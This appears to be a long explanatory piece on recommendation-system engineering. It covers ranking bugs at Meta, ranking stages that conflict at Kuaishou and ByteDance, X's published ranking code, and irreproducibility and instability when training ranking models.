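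Both descriptions could be accurate. The 30% is the peak rise in views of posts from one group of accounts. The other figure means that half of all views were at risk, not that half were of harmful posts. If posts from those accounts normally made up one view in 1,000, a 30% rise would take them to 1.3 in 1,000. That would be hard to see in the feed as a whole, but at Facebook's size it would still mean a great many extra views. Without the numbers of affected posts and extra views, nobody outside the company can say how much harm the bug did.

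The incident shows how long engineers can know about a ranking fault without being able to explain it. They had the code and the logs, and they could see the misinformation figures rising. But the original mistake came two years before its first visible effect, so a search through recent changes would not have found it. The surges also stopped and started without any fix. Perhaps the bug did nothing until some other part of the system changed, but Meta has never published the mechanism. Blaming the number of models or the way Facebook divided its teams would also be a guess. If the bug was in the demotion step, Instagram's later stability rule would probably have missed it, because every forecast could have stayed accurate.

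### Instagram's violent Reels

On 26 February 2025, Instagram's short-video feed, Reels, showed users around the world many videos of people being injured or killed. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* reports that Meta apologised the next day and said it had fixed "an error" that had caused the app to recommend videos it shouldn't have. Meta didn't explain the error. Newser's *'Error' Floods Instagram Reels With Violent Content* (2025) reports that the company said the problem was unrelated to recent changes to its moderation policies.

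The cause is still undocumented, and the best outside clue comes from Matthew Furman, a student who benefited. Furman, who ran more than 40 pages of violent videos, told CBS News that posts from a few months earlier had suddenly gone viral and that he gained about 200,000 followers that day. He concluded that Instagram had changed its algorithm. The sudden spread of old posts is equally consistent with a filter or demotion that had stopped working, a change to the score, or a faulty new model. Furman could not tell which, because he could see only his own pages' statistics.

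The two incidents differ most in how visible they were. The Reels error filled people's screens, users complained at once, and Meta had a fix within about a day. Facebook's bug changed a small part of a very large feed and took five months to fix. The Reels flood is hard to separate from the system's normal behaviour, although Meta treats it as an error. CBS News found that violent videos were still easy to reach on Instagram months later. It also identified more than 300 accounts that Instagram was recommending even though it had already flagged some of their posts as sensitive. Instagram's policy says that such posts may not be eligible for recommendation.

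### Who is responsible for a fault

The way companies divide work can also hide faults. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people in 2022 who built recommendation systems at seven large technology companies. They asked about fairness, such as whether a system serves different groups of users equally well. The companies split responsibility for fairness among several teams. Lawyers told the engineers which features they couldn't use, a data team supplied the data, and the engineers built and tested the model. A specialist fairness team typically gave its first comments after testing on real users had begun.

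Most of the engineers could decide for themselves whether to act on those comments. One said that if the fairness team wanted a feature removed, "normally we will simply do it", but that anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. This sorts requests by effort, but because of entanglement, the request that takes the least work may have the widest effects.

The engineers monitored their models after launch, but mainly for problems like outages. They didn't see unfairness as the same kind of emergency. One pointed out that nobody can check thousands of groups of users to make sure each is treated fairly. Faults that affect only some users are therefore likely to stay hidden longer than faults that affect everyone.

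Knowledge also gets lost over time. Half of the people Yan and colleagues interviewed had trouble reusing fairness measures that their own companies had developed. They could find the old code, but without any record of its context they weren't sure whether it still applied. Teams often wrote new measures instead, more than five in a typical project. Shankar and colleagues group similar complaints under "missing context", which covers poor documentation, features that somebody else built, and work done too long ago to remember in detail. Staff turnover can only make this worse, since the person who knew why a feature has a strange default value may change jobs and leave nobody who can explain it.

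Separate targets can also hide faults. Meta's article says it might be worth doubling a model's computing costs to raise time spent on the app by 1%, but probably not for 0.05%. A team can make that calculation for its own surface without knowing how the change affects others. Suppose the notifications team gets more people to open the app from an alert. Many of them look at one post and leave, so the feed model, which was trained on data from people who stayed longer, now predicts too many likes. The notifications team has met its target, but the feed team now has an unstable model that none of its own launches explains.

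Twenty-nine interviews can show that engineers run into these problems, but not how often the problems happen or what share of ranking failures they cause.

### Making the models more alike

Companies can also reduce the differences between their models. *Template-Driven Machine Learning Standardization for Large Model Fleets* (Liu, Landy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tried this with the models that rank its advertisements. Meta reported the results itself, in a version dated November 2026.

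Advertising models start out different because they predict different things, such as clicks or purchases, and run on different hardware under different limits. Engineers then improve each one separately by trial and error. One team adopts a new way of combining features, another finds that the method doesn't work with something the team added the year before, and a third never has time to try it. After some years, each model has its own history of changes. The researchers add that engineers are more eager to add new techniques than to remove old ones, so the models become bloated.

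This makes every improvement take a lot of work. If engineers have to try and tune each of *k* new techniques on each of a company's *n* models, they need about *n* × *k* rounds of tuning, or 3,000 rounds for 300 models and ten techniques. Techniques also interact, so finding the best combination for one model could in the worst case mean testing every subset, and ten techniques have 1,024 subsets.

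Meta instead uses six templates, which are standard model designs with most choices already made. Engineers test each new technique on a small group of representative models. They add it to the template if it improves accuracy by at least 0.05% on average and makes no more than 10% of the test models noticeably worse. Each team then builds its next model from the latest template, fills in what is specific to its product, and tunes only a few remaining settings.

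The researchers describe the total work as growing with *n* + *k* instead of *n* × *k*, though this sum isn't a count of tuning rounds. If engineers tested ten techniques on ten representative models for each of six templates, they would need 600 rounds of tuning, plus 300 steps that take much less work to build the individual models. Templates save a lot of work for a large collection of models, but the researchers accept that a very small one may not need them.

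The study covered 30 months and over 60% of the models in Meta's advertising system.

| Measure | Reported result | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline accuracy (NE) | 0.77% better on average | Launched models only; 0.74% if failed attempts count as zero |
| Main business metrics in A/B tests | 1.52% higher in total | Excludes results that were not statistically significant |
| Engineers' time per new model version | 92% less | Engineers reported their own hours; excludes the cost of building the templates |
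| Techniques launched, counted once per model | 6.3 times as many | Mostly because engineers updated five times as many models |

The 92% is the weakest of these figures. It comes from a comparison of ten engineers who used templates with ten who worked in the old way. According to deployment records, engineers in the first group each finished about ten model versions per half-year cycle, and those in the second group about two. If both groups worked the same hours, the templates took 80% less time per version. A fivefold difference is still large and, more surprisingly, the standard models were also more accurate than the custom-built ones. Liu and colleagues think this is because a central group can test each technique more thoroughly than a single team can, while separate teams are liable to mistake noise for improvement.

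The templates help engineers predict what a change will do, because a technique's effect on the test models is some guide to its effect on the others. Across 15 techniques, the correlation between the average gain on the test models and the average gain on a separate group was 0.805, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. That figure may also be a little high, because the researchers chose the set of test models that gave the highest correlation. They also point out that a bug in a template used by 50 models will show up quickly and need only one fix, but could affect all 50 until someone finds it.

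Templates have been less useful for helping engineers understand why a model behaves as it does. About 4.4% of the models performed badly when engineers moved them to a template, and Meta does not know why, though it suspects unusual data or very specialised goals. Engineers also add new techniques in batches, and at this scale they have no time to test each one separately when they deploy a model. A team can therefore launch a more accurate model without knowing which techniques improved it, or whether one of them made it worse.

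## Ranking stages that interfere with each other, and attempts to merge them

A more accurate model can make a feed worse, because each stage of a ranking funnel can only select from the items the previous stage passes on. Companies usually train the stages separately, with different features, computing budgets and metrics, so the stages often rate the same items differently.

Public logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, record which candidates each stage of its funnel discarded in January and February 2024. *UniRec*, by Kong, Wang and colleagues at Kuaishou (2026), describes this funnel. It has six stages, and the number of candidates falls from 8,000 to 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and finally 6.

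An item has to survive every cut, so small errors add up. If each of the five cuts had a 95% chance of keeping the video the user would like best, and the errors were independent, that video would reach the screen only 77% of the time.

### A better early model and a worse feed

Suppose early ranking receives six videos and passes three to late ranking, which shows two. Suppose also that the late-ranking scores match what the user wants. Engineers judge the early model by how many pairs of videos it orders the same way as late ranking does.

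| Video | Length | Late-ranking score | Position in old early model | Position in new early model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Long | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| B | Short | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Short | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| D | Short | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| E | Long | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| F | Long | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The old early model overrates long videos. It orders 8 of the 15 pairs correctly (53%) and passes B, A and F to late ranking, which then shows A and B. Their scores total 19.

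The new model has learned that most people skip long videos. It orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, or 80%, a big improvement by that measure. But this user loves long cooking videos like A, which the new model puts fourth. Late ranking therefore receives only B, C and D, and it shows B and C, with a total score of 13.

All of the new model's improvement came from sorting C, D, E and F, which the user never saw under the old model. An engineer could catch the problem by counting how many of late ranking's top two videos pass early ranking. That count falls from two to one with the new model. But this check requires late ranking to score the videos that early ranking would normally throw away, which is the computation the funnel exists to avoid, so a company can probably run it only on a sample of requests.

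Improving late ranking can cause the same kind of conflict. Kong and colleagues rebuilt two of Kuaishou's stages from the 2024 logs, training their own forecasting models because the logs don't include the originals. They measured agreement between the stages with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both stages put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in dispute is therefore:

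$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

When both stages used a simple learned weighted sum, τ was 0.48, meaning that they ordered about 26% of pairs differently. The researchers then tried a more elaborate scoring model at late ranking alone, with a fixed weighted sum at early ranking. Late ranking improved slightly on one of their two measures of quality, but τ fell to −0.04. The stages now ordered 52% of pairs differently, about as many as if early ranking were random. The share of late ranking's top ten videos that early ranking kept fell from 98% to 86%.

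### Later models learn from the survivors

Late ranking also depends on early ranking for its training data, because users can only react to videos that early ranking passes. Suppose early ranking passes only the best 50 of 1,000 long videos, and users like 30% of them. The late model learns to predict a 30% like rate for long videos. The early-ranking team then relaxes its model to pass 500 long videos, with an average like rate of 10%. If the late model has no other feature that separates the good ones from the rest, it keeps predicting 30% for all of them. Long videos then fill the feed until the late model has learned from enough new examples.

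Early ranking has to score thousands of candidates that the user will never see, but its training data may contain only items that users saw. In *OneTrans-V2* (2026), ByteDance's e-commerce engineers trained and tested both of their ranking stages only on items that users had seen. Good offline results are therefore limited evidence of how well early ranking handles the items it rejects.

### Patches that cause the next problem

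A team that notices a conflict usually fixes it at the stage it controls. At Kuaishou, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025), engineers apply hundreds of goals for users, creators and the platform itself at different stages. Fixing conflicts one stage at a time can lead to what the report calls "a recurring cycle of unexpected problems emerging alternately". Engineers keep adding patches, and the system becomes so bloated that it is hard to improve.

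The report doesn't describe a particular incident, but one might unfold as follows. Kuaishou wants to show more videos by new creators, so engineers raise those videos' scores in early ranking. More of them get through, but late ranking has little data on new creators and places their videos near the bottom. Another team responds by reserving one place in ten for new creators in the final rules. Weak videos fill some of the reserved places, and watch time drops. The late-ranking team traces the drop to creators with few followers and lowers their scores, so good new creators now struggle to get unreserved places. Each team had a sensible reason for its change, and all three changes are still in place.

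Zhou and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and the ByteDance engineers all describe the same inconsistency between stages. Zhou and colleagues had a reason to emphasize the funnel's faults because they were arguing for getting rid of it, but the other two groups keep the funnel.

### Coordinating the scores

The obvious remedy is to use the same weighted score at every stage. Kong and colleagues tested this with forecasts from Kuaishou's live system, using a late-ranking formula that they made up for the purpose:

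$$\text{score} = 1.5\,P(\text{click}) + 2.0\,P(\text{like}) + 3.0\,P(\text{long view})$$

In early ranking, they kept the click weight at 1.5 and tried every combination of the other two weights from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.1. For each combination, they compared how the two stages ordered videos on 10,000 requests. The two stages agreed most at weights other than 2.0 and 3.0. The same formula can produce different orders because the early and late models' forecasts differ in quality and the two stages see different sets of videos. For instance, if the early model's forecasts of long views are mostly noise, a weight of 3.0 adds a lot of that noise to the score.

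UniRec, the researchers' method, trains the two scoring functions together. Each stage has a small neural network that combines the forecasts into one score, and the two networks share embeddings. Early ranking learns to reproduce late ranking's order for the videos that reach both stages. It copies only the order, so it can still weigh its forecasts differently.

In the rebuilt funnel, UniRec raised τ to 0.60, compared with 0.52 for an earlier method that only trains early ranking to imitate late ranking. The stages still ordered about one pair of items in five differently. Forcing them to agree more seems to make ranking worse. On Kuaishou's production data, making the pressure to agree five times as strong lowered a measure of ranking quality from 0.785 to 0.769.

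Kuaishou tested UniRec on 5% of its traffic for nine weeks. Compared with the previous scoring functions, total watch time was 0.675% higher in the final week and the number of active users was 0.189% higher. None of the reported metrics fell, and the company has since launched UniRec fully.

Training the stages together also created a new problem, because both stages learned to favor long videos, which collect more watch time simply because they are long. Without a correction, videos of five minutes or more gained 25% in the final ranking relative to the baseline. Kong and colleagues reduced this gain to 3.2% by sorting videos into groups of similar length and comparing each one only with others in its group. A stage can sometimes correct another's mistake when the two disagree, but not when both have learned the same mistake. UniRec also makes the scoring step harder to interpret, because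 engineers can no longer inspect it as a short list of weights.

### One network, three stages

ByteDance's OneTrans-V2 keeps the separate stages but uses a single transformer for retrieval, early ranking and late ranking in an e-commerce service. The transformer processes the user's history once and stores the result. Each stage uses that result and its own inputs, but cannot read the other stages' inputs. Early ranking has thousands of items to score, so it gets one compact input per item, while late ranking gets several more-detailed inputs per item. During training, early ranking also learns to copy late ranking's predictions.

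The engineers decided not to replace the funnel with one generative model because late ranking relies on detailed features of each item, and recommendations can become substantially worse without them.

With OneTrans-V2, the share of item pairs that early and late ranking order differently was 6.7% lower than with separately trained stages, and the overlap between the two stages' top ten items was 31.4% higher. The engineers conclude that early ranking now discards fewer good items. This is likely, but they calculated both figures only on items that early ranking had sent to late ranking, so neither figure includes the discarded items.

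In a live test that gave the new system to half of the users, sales per user rose by 9.74% and the number of days on which people used the service rose by 0.25%. The same hardware could handle 3.2 times as many requests. Merging the models explains only part of the increase in sales, since the new network does 2.4 times as much arithmetic per request as the three models it replaced. When the engineers kept the network's size the same, training the stages together improved how well late ranking ordered items for each user by just 0.31%. Retrieval improved more, with its top result correct 15% more often.

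One of these experiments shows how closely the stages now depend on each other. At first the engineers prevented retrieval's training from changing how the network represents the user's history, and joint training improved late ranking by 0.21%. When they removed this restriction, the improvement grew to 0.31%, although they had changed nothing in late ranking. This connection helped here, but a fault in the shared history would presumably affect all three stages.

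A gain at one stage can also look much bigger than its effect on the whole feed. OneTrans-V2 has a setting that makes retrieval favour more valuable orders without retraining. At full strength, it raised sales by 26.7% among the items that this retrieval model supplied. In a second test, which used different strengths and counted sales from everything users saw, including items from other sources, the largest gain was 3.0%. Forcing retrieval to assume that the user would spend as much as possible raised the average order value by 38.9%, but the number of orders fell by a third and sales dropped by 7.7%.

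### Replacing the funnel

Kuaishou's OneRec replaces retrieval and ranking with a generative model, which produces recommendations much as a language model produces text. Kuaishou first gives every video three codes, from broad to narrow. The codes for a baking video might stand for food, bread and sourdough, though a clustering algorithm chooses the groups and nobody names them. OneRec uses the user's history to generate sets of codes, which the software matches to videos.

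OneRec first learns from videos that the old funnel showed, so at this stage it can only imitate the funnel. Zhou and colleagues then use reinforcement learning. The model generates codes for videos, a separate reward model estimates how much the user would like each video, and training makes the high-scoring videos more likely. This training caused more than half of the generated codes to match no video, which can't happen in an ordinary funnel. Adding a reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95%.

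In a one-week test, the generative model on its own roughly matched the old system. Time spent rose by 0.01% in Kuaishou's main app and 0.06% in its Lite app, both below the 0.1% the company treats as significant. Likes fell by 2.0% and 2.6%, respectively. Matching a heavily tuned funnel with one model is impressive, but the published gains came from a version that adds a selection step, in which the model generates up to 512 candidates and the reward model picks among them. This is quite close to retrieval followed by ranking. With this step, time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the Lite app.

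Even these gains partly reflect an unusual comparison. At busy times, Kuaishou saves computing power by showing some users videos that it ranked for an earlier request but didn't show. OneRec took over this part of the traffic, so its results were being compared with stale ones. When Zhou and colleagues also compared it with a group that always got fresh results from the old funnel, the gains shrank to 0.20% and 0.55%, and likes in the Lite app fell by 1.71%.

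The three systems' results can't be ranked against each other, because the companies measured different things against different baselines.

| System | What the company merged | Result of the live test | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniRec (Kuaishou) | The training of two stages' scoring functions | Time in app up 0.62% | Previous scoring functions |
| OneTrans-V2 (ByteDance) | The models, while keeping the three stages | Sales per user up 9.74% | Three separate models that used less computation |
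| OneRec (Kuaishou) | Retrieval and ranking, with a reward model to select videos | Time in app up 0.54% (main) and 1.24% (Lite) | Old funnel, including leftovers |
| OneRec (Kuaishou) | As above | Time in app up 0.20% (main) and 0.55% (Lite) | Old funnel, fresh results only |

OneRec makes some kinds of change easier. Without extra filters, it showed many more videos from content farms, accounts that mass-produce clips from other people's material. In a funnel, engineers might have needed a fix at several stages. In OneRec, they lowered the reward for such videos whenever their share went above a target, and the model showed 9.59% fewer of them with no loss of watch time. This is still a patch, but engineers only have to make it in one place. It also works only through training, so they can aim for fewer of these videos but can't rule out any particular one.

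Kuaishou has since built OneRec-V2; OneRec-Think, which adds written reasoning; and OneReason, which uses the language model Qwen3. *TGR* (2026), a report by Tencent, another Chinese internet company, includes them in a comparison of such systems. Tencent also wants to replace the whole funnel, but it is doing so one piece at a time and keeping its existing safety and business filters. One of its generative models now runs as an additional retrieval source, which raised the click rate by 0.60% and reading time by 1.70%.

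Even Kuaishou still uses the funnel alongside OneRec, its intended replacement. OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests in the company's main feeds in 2025, and a year later Kong and colleagues still found gains by coordinating early and late ranking.

### X's old and new systems

The system that X published in 2023 had many separately built parts. X's *the algorithm*, the code repository for that system, lists several of them:

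- SimClusters sorted users into communities.
- Real-graph predicted how likely one user was to interact with another.
- Tweepcred calculated each user's reputation with a version of PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages by their links.
- Graph-feature-service supplied counts, such as how many of the accounts a person follows had liked a given author's posts.

PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that X released the code for the system built around its Grok-based transformer on 20 January 2026. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, another component, finds posts from other accounts and then ranks both groups together. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, from the newsletter helloai, compares the 2023 design to a subway map and the new one to a straight line.

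The new system is simpler, but it is still a funnel, with a two-tower model for retrieval and the transformer for ranking.

### Did X remove the hand-written parts?

X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (rules of thumb). Later in the same documentation, X makes the narrower claim that there is no manual feature engineering "for content relevance".

The narrower claim, about the ranking model, is easier to believe. In the May 2026 release, the system still fetches data such as engagement counts, language codes and a score for the connections that two accounts share. According to Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter whose author read the new code, this is a Jaccard score, the number of shared connections divided by the number of distinct connections across both accounts. An engineer chose that calculation. Other parts of the system may use these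 values without the transformer receiving them, so they don't disprove X's claim about its ranking model, but they make "every single" hard to defend for the system as a whole.

Many heuristics remain too. X's documentation lists ten filters that run before scoring, including ones for old posts, blocked authors and muted keywords. Two more run after the system has chosen the posts. Engineers still set the weights that combine the transformer's predictions into a score. Machine Learning At Scale had assumed that this formula was gone, but found it in the May code with 22 weighted actions.

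After that sum, X applies two more hand-written adjustments. One is the reduction for repeated posts by the same author, described earlier, and the other changes the scores of posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, which X calls out-of-network posts. The developer nisalrenuja, in a walk-through of the code, gives the calculation as:

$$\text{final score} = \text{weighted score} \times \text{author factor} \times \text{out-of-network factor}$$

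These factors can reverse the transformer's ranking. In the first worked example, a political argument scored 0.29 and a friend's holiday photo 0.28. If the argument came from a stranger and the out-of-network factor were 0.75 (an invented value), its score would drop to 0.22 and the photo would rank first.

The transformer's design makes something like the author factor necessary. X prevents candidate posts from influencing one another inside the network, so a post gets the same score whichever other posts are in the batch. This makes scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse. It also means that the transformer can give high scores to eight posts by one author without adjusting for the repetition, so a later step has to do that. Machine Learning At Scale found an experimental component that would choose a varied set of posts by a more general mathematical method, so X may eventually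 replace the author factor.

X gives no count of the heuristics it removed, so "most" is hard to check. The claim seems fair for how the system judges a post's relevance to a user, but too strong for how it assembles a feed.

### Fewer parts, but harder to edit

The simpler design gives X less to maintain, and engineers no longer have to work out how a reputation score, a community model and a set of counts combine to affect a post.

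They have lost some control in exchange. Suppose the 2023 system was favouring well-known accounts too much. An engineer could look up the accounts' tweepcred values, see how they were calculated and try a different calculation, although entanglement would still have made the effect on the feed hard to predict. The transformer might learn a similar preference from users' histories, but no line of code would contain it, so engineers would have to change the training data, change what the model learns to predict, or add another factor after the score.

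Adding a factor is the quickest of these options, so the heuristics may well accumulate again. The formula had 22 weighted actions in May 2026 and about sixty predictions by August, although some of the increase could come from X publishing more of its code.

Some behaviour also belongs in explicit rules. When a user blocks someone, a filter can remove every post by that person, and an engineer can test that it does. A model that has learned to score those posts low would probably still let a few through.

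## Why retraining the same model can change its behaviour

An engineer can train a model twice with the same code, settings and data and get two models that rank posts differently, whereas rebuilding a filter from the same code produces the same filter.

In *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022), Shamir and Lin of Google give the example of someone searching for jobs who sees two attractive openings, picks one and leaves the other for later. When they repeat the search, the second job is missing, and nothing they try brings it back. Shamir and Lin call this problem irreproducibility. They accept that new data will sometimes change a list, but they are worried about differences that appear even when the data stays the same.

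### Where the differences come from

Before training, software sets a neural network's parameters to random values. Training then adjusts them a little at a time, and the result can depend on those starting values.

Take the earlier model that forecasts likes from past likes (L) and profile visits (V), but suppose that the two always occur together in the training data:

$$P(\text{like}) = 0.02 + aL + bV$$

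Users with both features like 22% of posts and users with neither like 2%, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 0.20 fit perfectly. Because L and V are always equal, each training step changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, so the gap between them never changes.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values of *a* and *b* | 0.15 and 0 | 0 and 0.15 |
| Final values of *a* and *b* | 0.175 and 0.025 | 0.025 and 0.175 |
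| Forecast with both features | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Forecast with past likes only | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Forecast with profile visits only | 0.045 | 0.195 |

The two runs make the same predictions for every training example, but completely different ones for an author whose profile the user has visited without ever liking a post. A real network has a huge number of parameters, and many combinations of their values fit its data about equally well.

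The order of the examples matters too, since an early batch full of football videos can push the parameters in a direction that later batches never fully reverse. The hardware can also change the result. Platforms spread training over many chips, which may finish their shares of a calculation in a different order each time, and the order affects the total because computers round as they add. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Tiny differences like this early in training can lead to very different models.

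Retraining a model from the same starting values can still change its forecasts. Shamir and Lin trained copies of a small advertising model from identical starting values, on billions of shuffled examples, and the copies' forecasts differed by 12% on average. They say that forcing every calculation to happen in the same order isn't practical with datasets this large. It would also only repeat one arbitrary result, and adding a feature could easily produce another.

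### Prediction difference

The 12% is a **prediction difference**, which measures how far apart two models' forecasts are on the same examples:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|p_{t,1}-p_{t,2}|}{(p_{t,1}+p_{t,2})/2}$$

Here *T* is the number of examples, and *p* with subscripts *t*,1 and *t*,2 are the two models' forecasts for example *t*. The formula divides the gap between the two forecasts by their average, then averages the result over all examples.

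Suppose a platform shows two videos to 1,000 users each, and each video gets 100 likes. Two training runs of the same model make these forecasts:

| Video | Real like rate | Run 1 | Run 2 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baking bread | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02/0.10 = 20% |
| Repairing a bicycle | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02/0.10 = 20% |

Run 1 puts the bread video first and run 2 puts the bicycle video first. The runs are equally accurate, because they make the same two errors with the videos swapped. Calibration and normalized entropy, which Instagram uses to monitor its models, would be identical for both.

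A viewer loses little here because the videos are equally good, but if the feed has only one place left, one creator gets all the views. A 20% difference won't reorder posts whose forecasts are far apart. It matters more in late ranking, where the posts have already passed several rounds of filtering and many probably have similar scores. The measure can also exaggerate the problem. If run 2 forecast 22% more likes than run 1 for every video, the prediction difference would still be 20%, but the order wouldn't change.

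### What Google measured, and what it tried

Google's search advertising system predicts whether a user will click on an ad, using a model with billions of parameters that learns from more than 100 billion examples. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) reports that predictions from copies of deep models like this can differ by as much as 20%. Shamir and Lin report that these differences don't shrink as the number of training examples grows.

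This causes trouble for engineers as well as users. An experimental model may do well in a live test, then lose its advantage when the team retrains it for launch. The team can't easily tell whether its idea was good or the first training run was lucky.

Google tried several remedies on its advertising models. The figures below come from both papers, which appear to describe the same system.

| Method | Prediction difference | Drawback |
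| --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary network | 17% | |
| Average of three networks | 12% | Less accurate than a single network of equal cost |
| Average of several networks, trained to differ from one another | 10% | Still several networks to maintain |
| One network with a smoother activation function | 7.5% | Too much smoothing reduces accuracy |

Averaging the predictions of several networks partly cancels their differences, as with the averaged forecasts described earlier. But each network needs its own embeddings, and fetching several sets slows training. Averaging also adds technical debt.

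The last method changes the activation function, a small calculation that each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Shamir and Lin think the jump can lock some units into one state early in training and force the others to adjust around them. Their replacement, SmeLU, puts a curve where the corner was:

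$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -\beta \\ \dfrac{(x+\beta)^2}{4\beta} & -\beta < x < \beta \\ x & x \ge \beta \end{cases}$$

Engineers choose *β*, which sets the width of the curve. A wider curve makes training runs agree more, but beyond a certain point the network no longer separates good items from bad ones. In a second Google system, one network with SmeLU replaced a group of networks. The prediction difference stayed the same and training was 33% faster. In a content recommendation system, recommendations swapped places 6% less often with SmeLU. That is a modest gain, and without the original swap rate it is hard to say how many users would notice.

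Another of Google's remedies addresses training runs that make the same predictions for different reasons. Ads at the top of a page get more clicks, and they are usually also the most relevant. One run might learn that position causes the clicks, and another that relevance does. The model from the first run will underrate relevant ads lower down the page, so the system will show fewer ads once that model goes live.

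Anil and colleagues penalised the model during training when its predictions for unusual cases, such as an often-clicked ad at the bottom of the page, were wrong on average. This steers every training run towards the same explanation. The difference between two retrained copies in how many ads they showed above the search results fell by 85%, while the model's average error rose by only 0.03%. The method depends on engineers knowing which unusual cases to include.

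### Equal on the test, different in use

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account of the problem. It calls a training process **underspecified** if the process can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out test data, which comes from the same source as the training data but wasn't used in training. Engineers can't use the test results to choose between these models, but the models may behave very differently when conditions change.

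In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, the number software uses to generate its random choices. On ordinary test photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photos was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

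Two copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary photos and on about half of the photos showing objects in less familiar settings and positions.

The researchers found similar problems in medical imaging, language processing and health records. They didn't study recommendation systems, but Google's advertising measurements make it reasonable to infer that the results apply to feeds. Conditions in a feed change all the time. For example, after the earlier redesign led users to open profiles by accident, run 1 would give the owners of those profiles a forecast of 0.045, and run 2 would give them 0.195. An A/B test of the two runs before the redesign would have found no difference.

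D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour that matters in use. For instance, a platform could compare several copies of a model on posts by new creators or in less common languages. That would catch some problems, but only in situations somebody thought to test.

### When training collapses

Some training runs fail outright. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) examines such failures in the models that rank YouTube's recommendations. Training normally reduces a model's loss, the penalty for wrong forecasts, but in these models the loss sometimes shot up, which engineers call divergence. A model often recovers fully from a brief jump. After a full divergence it can't recover, and its rankings are no better than random. In one run, the model was training normally at step 198,700,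 its loss had started to rise by step 198,800, and it was useless by step 198,900.

The researchers think this happens when training takes too large a step at a point where the loss is steeply curved. Here is the simplest case. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is 10*w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0. The slope is 20*w*. Each training step subtracts the slope times a learning rate *η*, which engineers choose:

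$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 20\eta w = (1 - 20\eta)\,w$$

If *η* is 0.09, each step multiplies *w* by −0.8, so *w* overshoots zero each time but gets closer, and ten steps reduce the loss from 10 to about 0.1. If *η* is 0.11, each step multiplies *w* by −1.2, and the same ten steps raise the loss from 10 to 383. The loss falls on this curve only if *η* is below 0.1, and a steeper curve has a lower limit.

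Ranking models seem especially prone to this. Their data keeps changing, so they never finish training and need a high learning rate to keep up, and a sudden change in the data can make the curve steeper. They are also larger than retrieval models and predict several actions at once using shared layers. A bad prediction for one action can disturb those layers and worsen the other predictions, which disturbs the layers further. Adding a feature or a new action to predict, both routine ways to improve a model, could be enough to trigger this.

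YouTube's engineers couldn't reliably measure the risk of a training failure in advance, so they had to train several copies of a model and count how many failed. They couldn't always reproduce a failure. Temporary fixes, such as raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training, worked until the model became more complex.

A common protection is gradient clipping, which shrinks a training step when the gradient (the list of slopes for all of a layer's parameters) becomes too large overall. Clipping can miss a problem in a few parameters. If a layer has a million parameters, each with a slope of 0.001, the gradient's overall size is 1. If one slope then rises a thousandfold, the overall size rises only to 1.41.

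Tang and colleagues created Clippy, a method that finds the most extreme change in each layer and shrinks the layer's whole step to limit it. With the settings they used, no parameter moves by more than half its own size plus 0.01. They tested it on three simplified versions of YouTube's model, all of which diverged without protection. With Clippy, all three trained successfully at twice the usual learning rate, while ordinary clipping failed to do this on the most complex one. That model reached an AUC of 72.37 with Clippy and 72.27 with ordinary clipping. AUC measures ranking accuracy, with random guessing scoring 50, and YouTube considers a difference of 0.1 very significant.

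The researchers ran each setup only three times, but YouTube has since put Clippy into some of its large production models. Clippy limits the damage from a dangerous step but doesn't remove the conditions that cause it, so engineers may still have to deal with divergence as models grow.

### Models that never stop training

Many platforms now update their models continuously instead of waiting for an engineer to decide to retrain them, so a feed can change even if nobody has touched the code.

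*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large system of this kind at ByteDance. The model first learned from stored data and then, once live, kept learning from users' actions as they happened. The system copied newly trained embeddings to the live model every minute or so, but copied the rest of the network only once a day because those parameters change more slowly. The live model therefore usually mixed parameters from different times, which caused no noticeable loss of quality.

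Frequent updates improve accuracy because people's interests change quickly. In a simulation on public advertising data, a model that didn't learn during the test scored about 79.4 on AUC. Updating it every five hours raised the score to 79.66, and every half hour to 79.80. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18%, depending on the day.

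Frequent model updates make a strange feed harder to investigate. ByteDance's Monolith saved a full copy of the training parameters once a day. If a user complained about what they saw at 3:10 p.m., the exact model that chose those posts might no longer exist, unless ByteDance also kept a record of every update.

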